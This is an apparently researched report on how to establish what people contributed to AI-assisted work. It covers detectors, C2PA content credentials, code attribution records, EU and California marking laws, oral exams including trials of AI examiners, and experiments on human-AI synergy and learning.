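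Recent results are more reassuring for some detectors. Isley and colleagues found no evidence of more false positives among international applicants or those who had taken an English test. But people applying to a competitive master's programme in English probably write the language better than most learners. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), Turnitin reported a significant difference only for texts under its recommended minimum of 300 words. The paper also mentions anecdotal evidence that detectors mistake autistic people's writing for AI.

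The effect may also depend on the language. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) found that essays by non-native speakers of Czech were on average less predictable than those by native speakers, the reverse of the English result. A detector that relies on predictability could therefore wrongly flag native Czech speakers more often than non-native speakers. Before using a detector, a university should test it on its own students' older work, in the language they write in.

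Even a detector without this bias could flag second-language writers more often, because they have more reason to use AI for translation and polishing. In the 2025 admissions cycle, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69.3% of international applicants and 38.6% of domestic ones. The programme banned AI, and most of these flags are probably correct. If it had allowed help with language, many of the flagged applicants would have done nothing wrong.

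### Wording, ideas and competence

Mira would probably fail both kinds of test because she left the AI's draft unchanged, even though the thesis was hers. Tom took his thesis from the AI but might pass because he reworded most of its sentences. A firm that used these results to decide who had done the thinking would wrongly reward Tom over Mira.

Karr and colleagues point out that detectors respond to traces of AI in the wording, not to who owns the ideas. In their experiment, Pangram flagged most of the polished abstracts, even though all of them described research that people had done and written up themselves.

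The results are no better as evidence of competence, since a student who can't follow an AI's argument can still put it into their own words and pass.

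## Signed origin records for files and code

A provenance record can name the camera or AI tool that produced a file and list the later edits, whereas a detector has to guess a text's origin from its wording. The leading standard for images, video and audio comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that calls its records Content Credentials. Programmers are developing similar records for code.

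### How a Content Credential works

In C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the technical specification, the basic record is a manifest. A camera, photo editor or image generator that supports the standard builds one in five steps:

1. It writes assertions, which are separate statements about the file, such as when the camera took the picture or which edits the user made.
2. It calculates a hash of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one byte. It stores this as another assertion, which binds the manifest to that file.
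3. If the file is based on earlier files, it lists them as ingredients and includes their manifests.
4. It writes a claim, which lists all the assertions with a hash of each.
5. It signs the claim with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and a certificate shows whose key it is.

To check a file, a program verifies the signature, recalculates the hashes and does the same for each ingredient. If someone has changed the picture or reworded an assertion, a hash will no longer match. An editor may remove an assertion from an ingredient's manifest, for example to hide a location. C2PA's *Content Credentials JSON (crJSON) File Format Specification* shows that the claim has a field for listing such removals.

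The signature usually belongs to the company that made the camera or software. According to Creator Assertions' *Identity Assertion* (2024), a person who wants their own name in the record needs an additional assertion that proves they control a digital identity and states their role.

### One photograph from camera to website

Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a flooded street, uses an AI tool to remove a parked van, and posts the result on social media.

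| Stage | What happens to the record | What someone checking the file sees |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | The camera signs a manifest with its model and the time | A photograph from that model, unchanged since the camera signed it |
| AI edit | The editor signs a new manifest and keeps the camera's as an ingredient | A photograph that someone edited with an AI tool, and its camera origin |
| Upload, record kept | The platform resizes the picture and adds its own manifest | The whole chain from camera to platform |
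| Upload, record stripped | The platform saves a resized copy without the manifests | Nothing about the picture's origin |

If the photographer had used an editor that ignores the standard but leaves the old manifest in the file, the hash would not match. A checker would then know that something had changed since the camera signed the picture, but not what.

Once the platform strips the record, the picture looks the same to a checker as an old photograph that never had one, or an AI image whose maker removed the record by taking a screenshot. A missing record is therefore weak evidence of anything. Il Sole 24 Ore describes C2PA as a register of provenance, not an AI detector, because it works only if the creator chooses to take part.

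As a partial remedy, C2PA also lets software put an invisible watermark in the picture or store a fingerprint calculated from how it looks. ImgKey's *Hard bindings vs soft bindings* explains that these "soft bindings" survive moderate changes that would break an exact hash. A checker can then use either to find a copy of the manifest in a database, if someone stored one there.

Even the complete chain leaves out much of the photographer's contribution. It can show that an AI tool removed the van, but not whether the photographer, a picture editor or the AI suggested removing it. It also can't show that the photographer waited three hours for the right light.

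### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular key signed the claim and that neither the claim nor the file has changed since. With a trusted timestamp, it can also prove that the file existed at a certain time, which could help settle a dispute over who had a design first.

A signed origin record does not prove that its assertions are true. *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, 2026) presents an AI-generated image that a public checking site identifies as an unedited photograph from Google's Pixel Camera app, although the app had C2PA's highest current security rating. Even a camera that works perfectly would sign a photograph of a printed AI image.

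Adding a person's identity doesn't solve this problem. If Tom, the analyst who took his thesis from an AI, signed his report as its sole author, the signature would prove that he had claimed sole authorship. The claim could still be a lie or an honest mistake, like any other declaration.

Signed records can also expose people who have done nothing wrong. Masnick (2026), in *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*, discusses a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS. A documentary filmmaker gives her name and email address when she installs C2PA-enabled software, and later wants to anonymously give reporters footage of corporate wrongdoing. The signed record in the footage could identify her even though she used no AI.

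### Adoption and audits of platforms

Many AI images and videos now have an origin record when they are created. OpenAI joined C2PA's steering committee in 2024, and IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* reports that both OpenAI and Google's Gemini attach C2PA records to their images. These records are often lost soon after. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* reports that a video from Sora, OpenAI's video generator, kept its record when the user clicked the download button but lost it when the user right-clicked and chose "Save as".

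Social platforms also handle signed origin records poorly. In a Washington Post test listed in the AI Incident Database, journalists uploaded an AI video with Content Credentials to eight platforms, and all eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was synthetic, and viewers had to open the description to see the disclosure.

Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* describes a larger audit from March 2026, which used more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of what Indicator posted there, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. An earlier Indicator audit found correct labels on 169 of 516 posts across the same five platforms. The newer figures look somewhat better for most platforms, but the two audits used different samples.

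One reason for the failures is that platforms check for different data. Meta's AI tool records an image's origin in a separate metadata field that Instagram sometimes recognised but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. Pinterest recognised OpenAI's C2PA data but missed Google's. These problems can be fixed, and some of the results may already be out of date. In May 2026 YouTube announced that it would also detect AI use automatically, according to The Washington Times (2026).

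The Verge reports that Meta first tagged pictures "Made by AI", then changed the tag to "AI Info" after photographers complained that it appeared on photographs they had only edited in Photoshop. The new wording is less wrong, but it creates a different problem for joint work because viewers can't use it to tell a photograph of a real street with a van edited out from an image of a street that never existed.

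### Marking AI contributions to code

Most programmers keep their code in Git, which stores each set of changes as a "commit" with an author's name and a message. Git's "blame" command shows who last changed each line. Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026) points out that the command doesn't show whether a human, an AI or both made the change.

The simplest remedy is a trailer, a line at the end of the commit message such as "Co-authored-by" followed by the AI's name. Some coding agents add one automatically. But developers can delete it, and it applies to the whole commit. Morph's *Agent Trace* (2026) gives the example of a commit in which a programmer wrote 200 lines, Claude generated 150, and the programmer edited another 50 that Claude had suggested. A trailer would mark all 400 lines the same way.

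*Agent Trace* (2026), from the AI code editor company Cursor, is a draft format for more detailed records. It stores which lines an AI contributed, which model wrote them and which conversation produced them. The link to the conversation is probably the most useful part, because a reviewer can use it to look up who chose the design. The line numbers show only where the AI's code ended up.

The format is still at version 0.1.0 and doesn't prescribe where to store the records or how to use them. Existing tools collect the data through hooks, small programs that run when a coding agent changes a file, so they are likely to miss code that someone copies from a chatbot in a browser. Developers also often merge or reorder commits before sharing them, which changes the commits' identifiers and can break the link to a record. To avoid this, the open-source tool agentdiff gives each record a separate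 identifier. It also signs its records, but like C2PA's signature, this protects a record from later changes and can't add information the tool didn't capture.

### Why a share of lines is a poor measure

Line-level records make it easy to calculate what percentage of a program an AI wrote. Classmethod's *Tracing the Lineage of AI Code with Agent Trace × Jujutsu* describes a dashboard Cursor already has, called "AI Share of Committed Code". The percentage may help a company track how much it uses the tool, but it is a bad guide to what the programmers contributed.

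Suppose a programmer and an AI each write 100 lines of a program, so the human share of the lines is 50%. The programmer then asks the AI for 800 lines of routine tests, and the human share falls to 10%, although the programmer has done slightly more work. Deciding what to build, rejecting a bad design and finding a security flaw may add no lines.

The largest study of this gap measures output, not human contribution. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) used data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub to compare those who adopted AI tools with similar developers who hadn't. Autocomplete raised the number of commits by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the cumulative increase to 140%, and autonomous agents brought it to 180%. But MIT Sloan reports that the 180% increase in commits led to only 50% more projects and 30% more releases,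 which are versions published for others to use.

The gap is even wider when output is measured in lines of code. Quartz (2026) reports that the study found 741% more lines of code and 20% more releases. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces and found moderately more new apps but no increase in total usage.

Demirer and colleagues explain this by saying that people remain the bottleneck. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. A value below 1 means that more of one adds little without more of the other. For example, if AI and human effort have equal weight in the standard formula, raising AI effort by 180% while human effort stays the same would raise output by about 24%, and even unlimited AI effort would raise it by only 26%.

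The bottleneck could shrink as agents get better at reviewing and testing code, so the 30% may not last. For now, a program with 90% AI-written lines may have depended heavily on the people who decided what to release. Programs with the same share of AI-written lines may also involve programmers of very different skill. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes a study of code written up to the end of 2024, in which less experienced programmers used AI the most but only experienced ones became more productive.

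### Marking duties in the EU and California

Laws now require some of these records, and several of the starting dates have moved:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | EU: Article 50 of the AI Act. California: the AI Transparency Act, originally due on 1 January |
| 30 September 2026 | California: an amendment, SB 1000, extends the Act to smaller AI providers |
| 2 December 2026 | EU: the grace period for marking ends for AI systems that were on the market before 2 August |
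| 1 January 2027 | California: duties for large online platforms |
| 2 February 2027 | EU: deadline for providers to make their watermark detection work together |
| 1 January 2028 | California: duties for makers of cameras and other recording devices |

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark the audio, images, video and text it produces in a machine-readable form, so that they can be detected as AI-generated. Faegre Drinker (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. A voluntary code of practice from June 2026 sets out how to comply. According to Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content* (2026), EU authorities judged the code adequate in July, although following it isn't conclusive proof of compliance. The code doesn't prescribe a single marking technique, so a company may combine signed metadata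 with watermarks (Tech Policy Press, *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*).

The European Commission's guidelines on Article 50 (2026) cover work that mixes human and AI material, but exempt standard editing, changes that don't substantially alter the user's input, and source code. Providers don't have to keep a full history of a file's origin and edits, so a mark can comply with the law without showing which parts a person made.

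California's Act covers images, video and audio but not text. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that SB 1000 removed the threshold of one million monthly users and took effect immediately. Providers must embed a hidden disclosure that includes the company's name, the AI system, the time, and whether the system "created" or "altered" the content. Minor changes such as cropping don't count. From January 2027, large platforms must also show users the origin data in a file, and must not knowingly strip it where keeping it is technically feasible, according to the text of AB 2713 on CalMatters (2026). These platform rules could fix many of the problems the audits found.

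Both laws mark the AI's involvement without measuring the human contribution. In California, the picture of the flooded street with the van removed would count as "altered". A picture made from a six-word prompt and one that an illustrator had directed through a hundred versions would both count as "created".

The EU comes closest to considering the human's part in a separate rule, Article 50(4), which requires publishers to label AI-generated text on matters of public interest. Publishers can omit the label if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for it, even if an AI wrote every word.

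## Questioning the author about the work

A signed record can show that an AI tool produced part of a file, but an examiner has to question the person who submitted it to find out whether they understand it. Universities already question doctoral candidates about their theses, and according to Times Higher Education's *Business schools bring back oral defences as student AI use rises* (2026), European business schools are now returning to the practice. In some recent trials, students typed their answers in a live session instead of speaking.

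### Choosing and marking the questions

An oral verification has five steps:

1. List the decisions the author had to make, such as the thesis, the method or a source they relied on. Leave out anything a person could explain from the assignment sheet or from general knowledge.
2. Draw several decisions at random.
3. Ask why the author made each one and what else they considered.
4. Change a condition and ask what follows, or ask for a small extension of the work.
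5. Score each answer against a rubric written before the session.

Suppose the investment firm questions Mira about her report. The examiner asks why late payments point to overstated sales and not to customers in financial trouble, and then what she would conclude if the company had just given every customer an extra 30 days to pay. Mira could have memorised an answer to the first question, but the second requires her to apply the argument to new facts. Storey (2026), in *When AI writes the doctoral thesis*, likewise recommends that thesis defences replace questions that let candidates repeat prepared material with questions that make them explore.

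Choosing exam cases at random requires real random numbers. In *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI*, Ipeirotis and Rizakos (2026) told an AI examiner to pick one of eight business cases at random, and it picked the same case in 6 of the first 7 exams. Students who compared notes could have prepared for that case. The next term, program code made the choice instead.

A good rubric gives more credit for explaining reasons than for remembering details. Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion (2026), in *Explain Your Code*, describe an AI examiner that questions students about programs they have submitted. An answer gets 5 points if it explains what the code does and why, 3 if it explains only what the code does, and 1 if the student can't explain the code or contradicts it. Forgetting a variable's name can't bring a score below 4.

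The rubric also has to account for hints. In *Scalable Conversational Assessment*, Challen and Zilles (2026) give full credit only for points that students raise without specific prompting. A student asked how the Turing test works gets full credit for naming the participants in the answer, but only partial credit for naming them after being asked "who participates?" Their AI examiner applied this rule badly. It gave the top grade to 20 of 40 attempts, whereas a different model that read the complete transcripts afterwards gave it to only 2. A human examiner who helps a struggling student towards the answer can also give too much credit.

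### Authorship and understanding

Someone can understand work they didn't make. Tom took the thesis of his report from an AI, but he could defend it well after an evening studying the argument. His defense would be good evidence that he understands the report, but not that he came up with the thesis.

People can also fail to answer questions about work they did themselves. In the memory experiment by Zindulka and colleagues, people often failed to recognise their own ideas after a week. Sarne and colleagues cite research from before generative AI in which about a third of beginners whose programs passed the automatic tests struggled to explain their code. A weak answer is therefore a reason to doubt someone's understanding, but it doesn't prove that someone else did the work.

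Sarne and colleagues score understanding and authorship separately. For authorship, their examiner rates how much a student talks like the code's author, for example by mentioning details that only someone who had worked on it would know. One student submitted code with strong signs of machine writing but explained it step by step, and got 92 out of 100 with authorship "established". Another couldn't explain a line in their own script, said they hadn't written it, and got 69 with authorship "not established".

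The system recorded authorship as not established in 19 of 461 exams. Staff reviewed these cases, and none of the ratings affected a grade. That was sensible, because nobody had checked the ratings' accuracy against a record of who wrote the code. An examiner who needs to establish authorship should ask how the work developed, including what the author tried and abandoned, and compare the answers with drafts or a process log. The session should take place within days of submission, before an honest author forgets the details.

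### How many questions to ask

*Using LLMs to support assessment of student work in higher education* (2025) proposes an AI examiner that asks four or five questions and then judges whether the student is the genuine author. So few questions can establish little, as a simple calculation shows.

Suppose the real author answers each question well with probability 0.9, and someone who only partly understands the work does so with probability 0.6. If the answers are independent, the real author's chance of getting at least four of five right is 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9⁵, or about 92%. The same calculation gives the rest of this table:

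| Pass mark | Real author passes | Person with partial understanding passes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 97% | 65% |
| 4 of 5 | 92% | 34% |
| 8 of 10 | 93% | 17% |
| 16 of 20 | 96% | 5% |

Asking ten questions instead of five halves the share of people who pass with only partial understanding, and real authors still pass as often. But ten questions of the kind Sarne and colleagues use would take nearly an hour, since they allow 16 minutes for three.

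As with detectors, the students who fail can include more real authors than others. If 900 of 1,000 students are real authors and the other 100 only partly understand their work, a pass mark of four out of five fails about 73 of the real authors and about 66 of the others. A fail should therefore lead to more questions rather than a misconduct charge.

However, free retakes are not a good solution. If everyone who fails can try once more with five new questions, over 99% of real authors pass, but so do 56% of the others. In the trial by Sarne and colleagues, students who sat the same exercise again scored a median of 11 points higher on their last attempt than on their first. Some had probably learned more, but students usually retook an exam after a low score, which is often partly due to bad luck. It would be safer to add up the results from both sets of questions.

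Real answers aren't independent either. A nervous author may do badly on every question, and someone who has carefully prepared one section will do well on every question about it. Additional questions therefore add less information than the table suggests. Examiners can reduce the problem by spreading questions across different parts of the work and kinds of decision.

### Agreement between examiners and with other marks

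The largest body of evidence on oral exams comes from medicine. Torab-Miandoab, Ghafourifard and colleagues (2026), in *Structured approaches to improving outcomes of oral exam*, reviewed 102 studies and found that structured exams, with set questions and scoring rules, were more reliable than traditional ones. Agreement between examiners in structured exams varied widely, from 0.47 to 0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and about half of the studies had small samples.

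A structured format doesn't guarantee that examiners will agree. In *Enhancing medical assessment strategies*, two groups of examiners marked 151 students in several formats. Their average marks out of 10 differed by about half a point in the structured format (6.26 and 5.78) and by about a quarter of a point in the traditional one (6.12 and 6.35). This doesn't show that the traditional format was better, because examiners can disagree widely about individual students and still give similar average marks.

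Two examiners can also rank students similarly and still give them different marks. Dubois and Lhotte (2023), in *Marking Correlation*, found a correlation of 0.76 between two teachers who marked the same project presentations in a master's course, but their marks differed by 6.3 percentage points on average and by as much as 12.5. For a student near the pass mark, the choice of examiner could decide the result. Challen and Zilles cite an estimate that examiners' strictness alone changed about one in 25 pass/fail results in a British clinical exam for doctors.

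A student's mark depends on the questions as well as the examiner. Sarne and colleagues had their AI mark the same transcripts repeatedly, and its scores typically varied by less than two points out of 100. But students' marks in two exams on different exercises had a correlation of only 0.31. They cite a similar figure, 0.34, for two five-minute exams that human staff gave in another course. With a correlation of 0.31, a course would have to average about nine exams to reach a reliability of 0.8 if the variation were all measurement error. Some of the variation was probably real, since a student may understand one program much better than another.

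Oral marks are moderately related to other measures of ability. In the same trial, they had a correlation of 0.42 with students' average grades across their degree, but almost none (−0.07) with the quality of the code being discussed, as rated by a separate AI. The course allowed AI assistance, so a plausible explanation is that good code was no longer strong evidence of the ability of the student who submitted it. In *Oral exams in introductory statistics class with non-native English speakers* (2024), the correlation between oral and written exam marks was 0.80, but the class was very small.

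An oral exam would add nothing if its marks correlated perfectly with those of written exams. But when the two marks disagree, these studies can't show which is closer to what the student understands.

### What human examiners cost

With human examiners, the staff time required grows with the number of students. In the course with two five-minute exams, 21 staff spent about 180 hours on 628 students, or roughly 17 minutes of staff time for each student's 10 minutes of questioning. Challen and Zilles cite another course in which examining 40 students took 20 hours.

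Some courses fit the questioning into existing classes. *Code Interviews* (2024) describes a programming course with over 200 students, which assigned three teaching assistants to each 50-minute class of 30. Each assistant could hold ten five-minute interviews, so they could see every student only if no interview ran over.

*Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews* (Fowles, Falor and colleagues, 2026) describes a more time-consuming version. The 96 students in a beginners' programming course could use AI freely, but after each weekly assignment they had a 15-minute interview about their code, which counted for 70% of the assignment's mark. The interviews took 24 hours a week in total. Students pasted in more of their code than the previous year's class, but their average exam scores weren't significantly different. This is encouraging, but the course also switched to recorded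 lectures and in-class exercises that term, so the interviews may not explain the result.

### Trials of AI examiners

An AI examiner can question many students at once, and the running costs are low:

| Trial | Students | Format | AI cost per exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ipeirotis and Rizakos, New York University | 36 in autumn 2025 and 37 in spring 2026 | Spoken, from home, 22 and 30 minutes on average | $0.29 and $0.96 for marking, plus a $99 monthly voice subscription |
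| Sarne and colleagues, Bar-Ilan University | 247, in 546 sittings in spring 2026 | Typed, on a locked-down computer, 16 minutes | At most $1.37 on average |
| Challen and Zilles, University of Illinois | 11 in spring 2026 | Typed, mostly as voluntary practice, about 20–30 minutes | $0.27 (median) |

These figures leave out most of the human work. At Bar-Ilan, a teaching assistant spent about 80 hours building the system and 40 hours running it. Human examiners would have needed about 146 hours just to hold the same exams.

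The New York exam was the final for a course on managing AI products, taught by Panos Ipeirotis. Students logged in from home at a time they chose and spoke with an AI that used a voice cloned from a business school professor (Fortune, 2026). The AI asked about each student's project, followed up on the answers, and went on to discuss a business case from the course. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 marked each transcript separately, then revised their assessments after reading one another's. Claude then combined the results.

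In the first term, the three models initially gave identical scores only 29% of the time, and Gemini's average was 3.3 points higher than Claude's on a 20-point scale. After the models had read one another's reasons, they gave identical scores 74% of the time, but models that have seen each other's scores may converge on a wrong one. The instructor's marks were closest to those of Gemini, the most lenient model, although he accepted most of the lower scores after reading the evidence for them. Ipeirotis and Rizakos acknowledge that only blind marking by human experts could show whether the grades are right.

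Students thought the exam tested the right thing but didn't enjoy it:

| Survey answer | Autumn 2025 (30 replies) | Spring 2026 (32 replies) |
|---|---|---|
| It tested my actual understanding | 70% | 66% |
| The questions were clear | 33% | 78% |
| It felt like a fair evaluator | 33% | 56% |
| It was more stressful than a written exam | 83% | 63% |
| I would prefer an AI oral exam to a written or human oral exam | 13% | 25% |

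Many of the early complaints had specific causes. In the first term, the AI asked several questions at once in 31% of its questioning turns, and students found the cloned voice aggressive. For the second term, Ipeirotis and Rizakos chose a calmer voice and added a program that caught most multiple questions, which cut the rate to 11%. The improved survey results are consistent with these changes, but different students answered the survey each time.

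At Bar-Ilan, students initially expected automatic tests of their code to reflect their understanding better than the AI exam would. Their opinion of the exam improved after the third exercise, when nearly all of them took their second AI exam. However, only about half of the students examined answered both surveys, and those who did had higher marks than the rest.

An AI examiner can also repeat one mistake across a whole class. The AI that reviewed the Bar-Ilan students' code wrongly took points off 148 of 216 submissions because of a fault in a file staff had supplied. Thirteen students appealed, and the course corrected everyone's marks. Only five appeals in the whole trial contested the oral mark, but staff upheld all five, so appeals to staff are worth keeping even when few students use them.

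### Fairness objections and replies

**Fluency.** An examiner may mistake a quick, confident answer for a good one. *AI has universities talking about oral assessment* (Wright and Ji, 2026) warns that universities may reward students who have had more practice at academic conversation. It recommends teaching students to speak, letting them practise, and leaving verbal polish out of the marking criteria. The New York rubric, by contrast, made communication one of its five criteria. That may suit a course for future managers, but it makes the mark a less direct test of understanding.

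Changing the rubric is easy and clearly sensible, but Wright and Ji base their advice on interviews with university staff, not on a comparison of marks. Having students type their answers doesn't remove the problem either. At Bar-Ilan, students who typed more got higher marks, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.44. Longer answers may have been better, or the AI may have given higher marks for length itself.

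**Stammering.** About 1% of adults stammer, and an examiner can mistake a silent block for ignorance. *In the scramble to AI-proof assessment, fluency isn't competence* (Hurst, 2026) argues that 25% more time doesn't help someone get past a block or relieve the pressure of speaking live. The New York examiner made things worse by interrupting silences with "Are you there?", at first after only five seconds. Raising the limit to 15 seconds didn't stop the complaints, and Ipeirotis and Rizakos now plan to use 30.

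Hurst suggests recorded presentations followed by written questions. This removes the live audience, but it also gives students time to ask an AI before they answer. A live typed exam in a supervised room avoids both the audience and the AI help, and the Bar-Ilan trial shows that a university can run one for a large class. The trial doesn't show how students who stammer would do in such an exam, so a university should let them choose between formats.

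**Anxiety.** The usual response to anxiety about oral exams is to let students practice, and an ungraded session is easy to offer. Challen and Zilles cite a programming course in which students' stress fell after their first oral exam. But in the New York survey, all nine respondents who had taken an oral exam before found the AI exam more stressful than a written one, though some students with anxiety-related accommodations said it was less stressful than a typical exam. These surveys measured how students felt, not whether anxiety lowered their marks.

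**Accent and second language.** Speech recognition can mistranscribe students with an accent, and students speaking a second language may struggle to find the words even when the software transcribes them correctly. One international student in New York described the difficulty of "articulating my thoughts under pressure in English". The university added a live transcript in the second term, but this helps only with transcription errors.

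If a transcript is wrong, lecturers at IMM Graduate School in South Africa give credit for what the student said in the recording. But according to *AI puts exam answers on trial* (Russo, 2026), they listen only to answers the software flags and up to 20% of those it approves, so they could miss some errors.

Letting students choose their language is a stronger remedy where staff or software can support it. At Bar-Ilan, students could take the exam in Hebrew or English. On the third exercise, the median mark was 82 in English and 88 in Hebrew, but the difference was not detectable after accounting for students' average grades. Only about 20 students chose English, so the trial could easily have missed a real disadvantage. In the small statistics class, students with better English test scores tended to get lower oral marks, but only seven students reported their English scores.

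**Examiner bias.** An examiner may favour students who seem familiar or ask them easier questions. The best-supported response is to use set questions and written scoring rules, because medical evidence shows that structure improves reliability. But two examiners can agree because they share a prejudice, so consistent marks can still be biased. Recording the session lets someone else check the mark, and a second marker who reads an anonymous transcript can't react to a student's accent or appearance. An AI examiner applies the same instructions to everyone, but it may still treat groups differently, and Ipeirotis and Rizakos didn't test whether theirs did.

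### AI help during a remote exam

A student at home can have another AI listen to the questions and supply answers through an earpiece. Follow-up questions expose a memorised script but don't prevent this, because the other AI can answer them too. The New York students had to record themselves on a webcam, which may discourage a friend from whispering answers. But Ipeirotis and Rizakos concede that if a fluent student repeated an AI's answers naturally, neither the video nor the transcript would reveal it.

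The most reliable safeguard against outside help is to control the room and the computer. Bar-Ilan students left their belongings in a corner and used a computer that blocked other programs, while two cameras recorded them. The instructor watched about five minutes of each hour of recording and found no violations. Challen and Zilles also ran a pilot exam on locked-down university computers. These precautions make outside help much harder, but they give students less choice of when and where to take the exam, and the New York students praised flexible scheduling most.

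## Testing people with and without the AI

The direct way to find out how well someone would write their next report is to give them new tasks of the same kind, some with the AI and some without, and to have the AI do those tasks alone. Oral questioning can show whether they understand a report they have submitted, but it is only an indirect test of how well they would write another.

### Augmentation and synergy

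The three scores give two differences:

augmentation = together − person alone

synergy = together − the better of the two alone

In the investment firm, where the AI alone scores 70, the numbers are:

| | Alone | With the AI | Augmentation | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainee | 20 | 72 | 52 | 2 |
| Analyst | 50 | 80 | 30 | 10 |
| Senior analyst | 78 | 80 | 2 | 2 |

The trainee gains the most from the AI but adds only 2 points to what the AI would score alone. Synergy can also be negative, as with the model that scored 85 alone but 80 with the analyst.

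Researchers draw tasks from a common pool and randomly choose which ones each person does alone and which with the AI, so that nobody repeats a task and neither condition gets the easier ones. They also have to account for the order of the tasks, because people improve with practice and get tired. Most studies leave out the AI-alone condition, although it is usually the least expensive of the three to run and researchers can't calculate synergy without it.

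### What the pooled experiments show

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled over 100 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. On average, people working with an AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. By the same comparison, they did better when the human was the stronger partner and worse when the AI was. According to a summary in *Confirmation bias* (2025), they also tended to do worse on decisions and better on creating content, and the experiments from 2022–23 showed no overall effect.

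The same researchers' follow-up doesn't show people combining better with chatbots than with earlier systems, though that last result had made this plausible. For *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents find and code experiments on generative AI, and the October 2026 run covered 420 papers. Augmentation averaged 0.53 standard deviations, close to the 0.64 in the earlier data. Synergy averaged −0.35, but the margin of error overlaps with that of the earlier synergy figure, so this doesn't show that combinations have got worse.

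Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI alone, so the synergy figure depends on a small and possibly unusual part of the research. Results also varied widely between experiments. Combinations tended to do better on both measures when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, but Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis to test in new experiments.

A pair can do worse than its better member because people reject good advice and accept bad advice. They can learn to tell good advice from bad only if they find out whether the AI was right, and most of the older experiments didn't give them this feedback. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed those experiments. When the AI explained its advice, synergy was positive in studies that gave participants feedback and negative in studies that didn't.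 Some of the negative average may therefore come from pairing people with an unfamiliar AI and giving them no way to learn its faults.

### Separate abilities for working alone and with an AI

Averages like these don't show whether the people who do best alone also do best with an AI. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, examined this using 11,008 answers from 667 people to 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each person answered three questions alone, then nine with either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B.

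Their model gives each person two abilities and each question two difficulties:

chance of a right answer alone = 1 / (1 + e^(β − θ))

chance of a right answer with the AI = 1 / (1 + e^(β + γ − κ))

Here θ is the person's ability without the AI, κ is their ability with it, β is the question's difficulty without the AI, and γ is the change in difficulty when the AI is available. If θ is 0, κ is 1, β is 1 and γ is −0.5, the person has a 27% chance of answering correctly alone and a 62% chance with the AI. Estimating the difficulties separately prevents people from being rated as more able just because they happened to get easy questions.

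People alone got 55.5% of the questions right, GPT-4o alone 71% and Llama alone 39%. After adjusting for ability and difficulty, access to GPT-4o raised people's scores by 24 percentage points and access to Llama by 16. Riedl and Weidmann call these gains synergy, but by the definitions above they are augmentation. There was some synergy in the stricter sense, since people with either model beat both that model alone and people alone.

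This result is better than the pooled experiments would suggest, and conversation may be part of the reason. With the chatbots, people improved even on questions that the AI could not solve alone. Riedl and Weidmann also analysed an older dataset in which 1,621 people answered questions either alone or with fixed advice from an AI that they couldn't talk to. On every question where that AI was wrong, people who saw the advice did worse than people who worked alone. But the two datasets used different questions and AI systems, so conversation may not explain the whole difference.

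The correlation between aided and unaided ability was 0.34. Three questions are very few for measuring someone's unaided ability, and among people who had answered six alone the correlation was 0.64, which is probably the better figure. Even if the true correlation were 0.79, the top of the margin of error, about 38% of the variation in aided ability would be unrelated to unaided ability. An exam without AI is therefore a useful but incomplete guide to how well someone will work with AI. The estimates are too rough to rank individuals, and Riedl and Weidmann don't try to.

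They also found that unaided ability predicts aided ability, though it counts for about half as much as it does when people work alone. The other predictor they report is theory of mind, the capacity to work out what someone else knows and intends. Language models rated each person's prompts for signs of it, such as tailoring a request to what the AI was likely to know. People with higher ratings gained more from the AI, and people got better replies on questions where their own rating was higher than usual.

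The evidence for this trait is suggestive at best. The ratings come from the prompts, so a clear prompt could earn a high rating and a good reply even if the writer hadn't thought about the AI's knowledge. Human raters agreed poorly about the same conversations. The rank correlation between theory of mind and the part of people's ability with the AI that was unrelated to their ability without it was only 0.22, too low for employers to use in hiring.

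### Taking the AI away afterwards

Working with an AI can also change what people are able to do alone. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the school mathematics trial that Ansari cites. The working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes four 90-minute sessions in about fifty classes at a Turkish high school. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, then the pupils practised and took a closed-book exam on very similar problems. Some classes practised with only their books and notes. Others had GPT Base, which worked much like ChatGPT, or GPT Tutor, which had the solutions, teachers' notes on common mistakes, and instructions to give hints but not the answer.

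| Practised with | Practice score (out of 100) | Exam score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

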